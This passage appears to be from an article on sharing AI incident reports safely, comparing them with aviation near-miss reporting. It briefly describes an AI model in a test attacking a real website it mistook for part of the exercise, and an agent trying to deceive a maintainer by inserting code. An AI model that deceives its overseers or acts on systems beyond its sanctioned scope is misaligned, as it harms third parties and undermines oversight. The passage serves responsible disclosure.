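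The useful lesson can still be general. In one OpenAI test, a fictional company's name happened to match a real web domain, and the model attacked the real site while believing it was still in the exercise. A one-sentence description of that mistake is enough for any tester to check for it, without knowing whose site it was.

### Hazards that remain after the names are gone

A report about two conflicting charts is safe to publish once NASA removes the pilot's name. But a report about an AI agent may contain a working attack, a way around a filter or instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and removing names doesn't make any of these safer. The code from AISI's tests, for example, would be just as useful to an attacker without the maintainer's name.

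Wei and Heim distinguish between sharing information about safety hazards, which is critical for learning, and sharing security vulnerabilities, which carries risks. A single AI near miss can contain both. When an agent tries to deceive a maintainer, for example, the attempt offers a safety lesson, but publishing the code it tried to insert could help an attacker. A program that searches for names and addresses can't separate the two, so someone with security training has to do it before publication.

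Eurasia Review suggests giving confidential technical reports to regulators and affected operators, and a summary to the public. In aviation, ASRS similarly sends its alerts to organisations that can act on them. With ordinary software, the confidential details can often be published once the developer has fixed the flaw. Wei and Heim caution that weaknesses in an AI model may be harder to fix, so a prompt that made one agent misbehave could remain dangerous for as long as anyone runs that model.
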